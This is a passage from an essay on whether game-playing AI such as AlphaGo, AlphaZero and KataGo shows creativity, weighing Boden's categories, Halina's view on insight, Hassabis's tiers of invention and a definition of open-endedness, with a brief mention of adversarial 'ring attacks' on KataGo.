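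A last proposal is to update the victim network during the attack. If KataGo's operator noticed that one opponent kept winning in the same way and updated the network in response, the adversary would have to keep finding new methods. This wouldn't help against an attacker who trains on a private copy of KataGo before playing the public one.

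## Whether these strategies count as invention

The ring attacks show that KataGo's play has gaps, but not how new the programs' best ideas were. Writers often disagree about this because they mean different things by "new". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, has used two meanings. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, he calls move 37 creative because people hadn't known of it or anticipated it. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he says AlphaZero's insights are creative because people didn't give them to the program.

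Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to whoever produced it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has had it before. The five professional joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered were only P-creative. Move 37 is harder to classify. Nobody had played it in that exact position, but the same is true of almost any move after the opening, so its classification depends on whether that kind of move was new. An Younggil's review called the shoulder hit "rare", which is a weaker claim than saying it was new.

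### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also sorted creativity by how an idea comes about:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. A school of painting is one example, and its rules are mostly unwritten.
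- Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new area of chemistry.

Boden uses chess to illustrate exploratory creativity. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she points out that people have played every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, while chess has far too many possibilities for that, so someone who finds a new idea among them is exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also classifies move 37 as exploratory and suggests that transformational creativity may be the hallmark of an artificial superintelligence.

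Exploratory creativity can be significant. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy reports in *Three Types of Creativity* that Boden thought exploration made up 97% of human creativity.

AlphaZero's chess is partly combinational. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle from the grandmaster study, it combined two ideas strong players already knew, provoking a weak pawn move and sacrificing a queen. Its long sacrifices look more like exploration. Silver describes a game in which it gave up four pawns and offered a fifth. But programs can also find new combinations without self-play. Boden credits Deep Blue with some, including one so unlike a computer's play that Kasparov accused its makers of cheating. Deep Blue's programmers took its criteria for judging combinations from grandmasters, while AlphaZero developed its own through self-play.

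### Which space did AlphaGo change?

The philosopher Marta Halina argues in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo's creativity was transformational. She uses another of Boden's definitions, in which a conceptual space is a "disciplined way of thinking" that some social group knows and values. By this definition, the space is the way people think about Go, which can change while the rules stay the same.

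Players learn Go partly through proverbs, such as "the second line is the route to defeat". AlphaGo introduced a joseki, the giant crawl, that consists of playing repeatedly on the second line. AlphaGo also often plays elsewhere one or more moves before professionals would consider a joseki finished. Halina concludes that AlphaGo radically changed how people understand the game.

Boden's writing supports Halina's reading of "space", but Boden sets a strict test for a transformation. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) quotes her as saying that a transformation makes possible thoughts that were "literally inconceivable" before. Move 37 fails this test, since teachers must have considered shoulder hits of this kind to advise against them. The 3-3 invasion also fails, because players already knew it. In both cases, the programs changed how people evaluated an idea they already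 had.

Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred, because even a trivial rule change allows something that wasn't possible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference as one of degree. Hard constraints limit some searches, and biases limit others. A low prior probability for a move is a bias, since AlphaGo could always overcome it with enough visits. Traditional teaching probably biased human players in a similar way.

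It's also unclear who did the transforming. AlphaGo Zero never learned the proverbs, so it had no convention to break. Professionals had learned them, and they changed how they thought when they adopted the programs' moves. The original AlphaGo is a better example for Halina, because it started from human moves and sometimes departed from them.

### Tree search and animal insight

Most of Halina's article is about a different question, whether AlphaGo solves problems the way insightful animals do. Psychologists who study animals define insight as reaching a complete solution suddenly, without trial and error. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string that is too long to pull up in one go. Some ravens solve this on the first trial by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and repeating until they reach the food.

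Researchers usually attribute such feats to two abilities, simulating actions before taking them and understanding general properties, such as weight or rigidity, that apply in many situations.

Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first. Its tree search tries out moves in a simulated game without committing to them, and can find a good move even if training never rewarded it. But she thinks it lacks the second, because its networks fit only a 19 × 19 board with one set of rules and one komi. Unlike a human player, AlphaGo can't quickly adapt to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for occupying all four corners. She concludes that AlphaGo lacks animal-like insight, and that transformational creativity therefore doesn't require general understanding.

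No published reply seems to address Halina by name, but other evidence is relevant to both parts of her argument. Move 37 is a weak example of mental simulation, because it probably depended more on the value network's evaluation of the position than on calculation. That network learned by trial and error from the results of millions of games, whereas the animal experiments are designed to rule out trial and error.

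Halina describes a similar problem with Betty, a crow that bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. This looked like insight until researchers learned that wild crows of her species make hooked tools.

The restriction to one board size and one komi is particular to AlphaGo. KataGo handles several board sizes and rule sets, but it had practised on all of them. The ring attacks suggest that Halina, if anything, overestimated how general these programs' understanding is, since what KataGo learns doesn't transfer reliably even within ordinary Go.

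### A new strategy or a new game

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, considers AlphaGo creative but ranks its achievement below invention. In a 2023 talk cited in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), he described three tiers of creativity in AI: roughly, interpolation fills in between known examples, extrapolation goes beyond them, and invention produces something of a new kind.

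In his March 2026 anniversary essay, Hassabis credits AlphaGo with finding "entirely new strategies" but calls move 37 only a glimpse of what AI might do. He writes that for "true original invention", a system would have to "invent a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

This distinction makes sense given how the programs learn. The rules of Go determine who won, so a computer can calculate the reward automatically. Nobody knows how to write a reward that measures whether a game is worth studying. The experiments with altered chess rules and generated puzzles came closest, but both relied on people to judge the results.

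Hassabis's test would also take a long time to pass, because people can show that a game is worth studying only by continuing to study it. People have played Go for more than 3,000 years.

Inventing a game as good as Go would be too hard a test of creativity in general. Boden recalls Seymour Papert's warning about the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of calling AI a failure because it can't match the greatest human achievements. Lee Sedol hasn't invented such a game either, and people still call his move 78 creative. Hassabis avoids this mistake because he uses the test to identify what is still missing, not to deny that AlphaGo's moves were creative.

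### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness without using the word "creative". They call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

The observer studies the first $t$ outputs and tries to predict a later one, $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that prediction. The outputs are novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is an even later output $T'$ with

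$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so something harder to predict is always still to come. They are learnable if studying more of them always helps, which means that for any $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Suppose a Go player has studied the first 10 versions of a program. The player wrongly predicts 40% of version 20's moves and 50% of version 40's, so version 40 is more novel. After also studying versions 11 to 15, the player wrongly predicts only 35% of version 20's moves, so the program's play is learnable.

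Novelty and learnability both matter. A television showing random noise is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer knows how the noise behaves. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, each one is new, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next.

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind give AlphaGo as their first "archetypal" example. The outputs are the versions of the program that training produces, and the observers are people. AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would rarely choose. People improve by studying it, but further training produces versions that beat even them.

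The evidence for learnability is weaker than this suggests. Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues for the claim that people can win more often against AlphaGo by learning from it, but Shin and colleagues studied games between people and used KataGo to rate the moves. Their results suggest that professionals learned from the programs, but not that the professionals got closer to beating AlphaGo.

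Go is finite, so the novelty can't last forever. A program that reached perfect play would have no better strategy left to find. Hughes and colleagues allow for such limits by letting a system count as open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

They think the game itself imposes a more basic limit. This kind of self-play can't combine insights from unrelated fields, which new science or technology often requires. The rules keep the search manageable, and people find the results novel and learnable largely because people invented the game.

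The definition depends on the observer. Move 37 would be much less surprising to a recent KataGo network than it was to Fan Hui. The definition also doesn't measure skill. The adversary that beat KataGo plays like a beginner, but its method surprised experts and Kellin Pelrine could learn it, so its play was also novel and learnable, at least for a while.

### Goals the programs didn't choose

Some researchers think a system needs to choose its own goals to make great discoveries. Budd and Scarfe present the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's case against fixed objectives. He argues that the steps toward an ambitious goal often look unrelated to it, so a search that rewards only visible progress will miss them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead.

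The psychologist Mark Runco objects to crediting AI systems with creativity. He argues that a creator should find its own problems and want to solve them, and that AI systems do neither, so he calls their output "pseudo-creativity".

Silver has some sympathy with this view. In 2019, he described reinforcement learning as a way for a system to learn to achieve "the goals we set it". But he pointed out that babies learn a lot without any final goal, and wanted AI systems to do the same. Hughes and colleagues likewise think that agents that set their own goals could keep generating new experience.

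At least in a game, a program can discover superhuman strategies without choosing its own goals. People chose the games and the rewards for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the programs still found strategies that experts had missed.

Stanley's supporters could reply that self-play differs from an ordinary fixed objective because the opponent improves along with the program. This supplies the intermediate steps that Stanley thinks a fixed goal lacks. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol, by contrast, would lose every game and learn little from the results.

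The patterns self-play missed are better evidence for Stanley and Runco, since people had to add the chess fortresses and the large rings to the programs' training. But the adversary that discovered the ring attack also had a fixed goal, and its makers had only given it a different opponent. The programs benefited when someone chose new problems for them, but there is no evidence here that the programs had to choose the problems themselves.

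An experiment Boden describes suggests that the closed game may matter more than the fixed goal. Researchers at the University of Sussex tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, by making random changes to real hardware and keeping the best results. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. They had fixed the goal, but the physical world allowed a solution they hadn't thought of. A Go program can't do anything comparable, because the rules define every move it could make.

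### Who has to recognise the value?

Budd and Scarfe quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that a creator must be able to understand and judge what it has made, and that no computer could do this yet. Boden also counts value as part of creativity, but she leaves the judgement to society, which can take a long time to reach it, as it did with Van Gogh, who sold only one painting in his lifetime.

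AlphaGo could judge move 37 in the sense that its search rated the move highly. It had also estimated that a person was unlikely to play there, but it didn't connect the two estimates, and people had to notice what was special about the move. A programmer could easily make a program flag moves with a low prior and a high value. That would find surprising good moves, but it wouldn't pick out the beautiful or instructive ones, and in the puzzle study people still made better selections than the automatic tests.

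*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that Boden built her scheme around human creators, and lists surprise at one's own work among the things AI may lack. AlphaZero has something similar that can be measured, a large training error when its search favours a move to which the network gave a low probability. Whether that counts as surprise depends on whether surprise must involve a feeling.

Understanding is a stricter requirement than explanation. *Learning to Play* notes that a chess program can prove an endgame move is best without understanding the position, even if its explanation is identical to a person's. On that view, AlphaGo wouldn't meet Mitchell's condition even if it could explain move 37 perfectly.

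Others credit AlphaGo's developers. Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) claims that AlphaGo chose moves only because its training data suggested they were good, and that the creative initiative came entirely from DeepMind's team. On this view, our surprise at its moves shows only that complex programs are hard to predict.

The point about surprise is fair, because programs often do unexpected things that are useless. But the human games in AlphaGo's training data made it less likely to play move 37, and the program generated the rest of the data itself. People can also build something that outdoes them. Boden's example is AARON, a painting program whose creator, Harold Cohen, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. DeepMind's team deserves credit for the method, but nobody on the team could have told AlphaGo to play move 37.

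### Problems without a certain score

Hassabis argues that AlphaGo's methods carry over to science. His examples include AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaEvolve, which found a new way to multiply matrices. He calls this discovery AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment".

Dean is more cautious about how much of this comes from AlphaGo. She doubts that AlphaEvolve inherited AlphaGo's ideas, despite the name. She says MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns to plan without knowing the rules, improved video compression at YouTube and memory use on chips by about 4% each. More specialised descendants brought improvements of 5 to 30%. These gains are useful, but their size doesn't show whether the underlying ideas were new.

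Many of these problems resemble games in that a computer can score each attempt exactly and with little computation. It can check a formal proof, count the steps in a multiplication method or measure the size of a compressed video. A program can therefore make millions of attempts.

The computer scientist Alexei Efros, quoted in SciLogs' *Beyond the AI paradox*, doesn't expect a computer artist any time soon. He reasons that chess is a "closed universe" with a fixed board and a clear objective, while nobody knows what people will count as art in a hundred years. His argument depends on art having no agreed score, so it wouldn't apply to a field that is merely very large.

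Much of science lies in between, because experiments can test an idea but are slow and expensive. Hassabis gives the example of a system in which AI agents debate hypotheses. It independently reached the same explanation of antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. In Boden's terms, the hypothesis was at best P-creative, since the researchers had it first. They could tell it was good only because they had already done the experiments.

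Mistakes are also harder to find without a definite score. Wang and colleagues could prove that KataGo misjudged rings of stones by counting the games it lost. A program that proposed hypotheses might have a similar blind spot, and researchers could need years of experiments to notice it.
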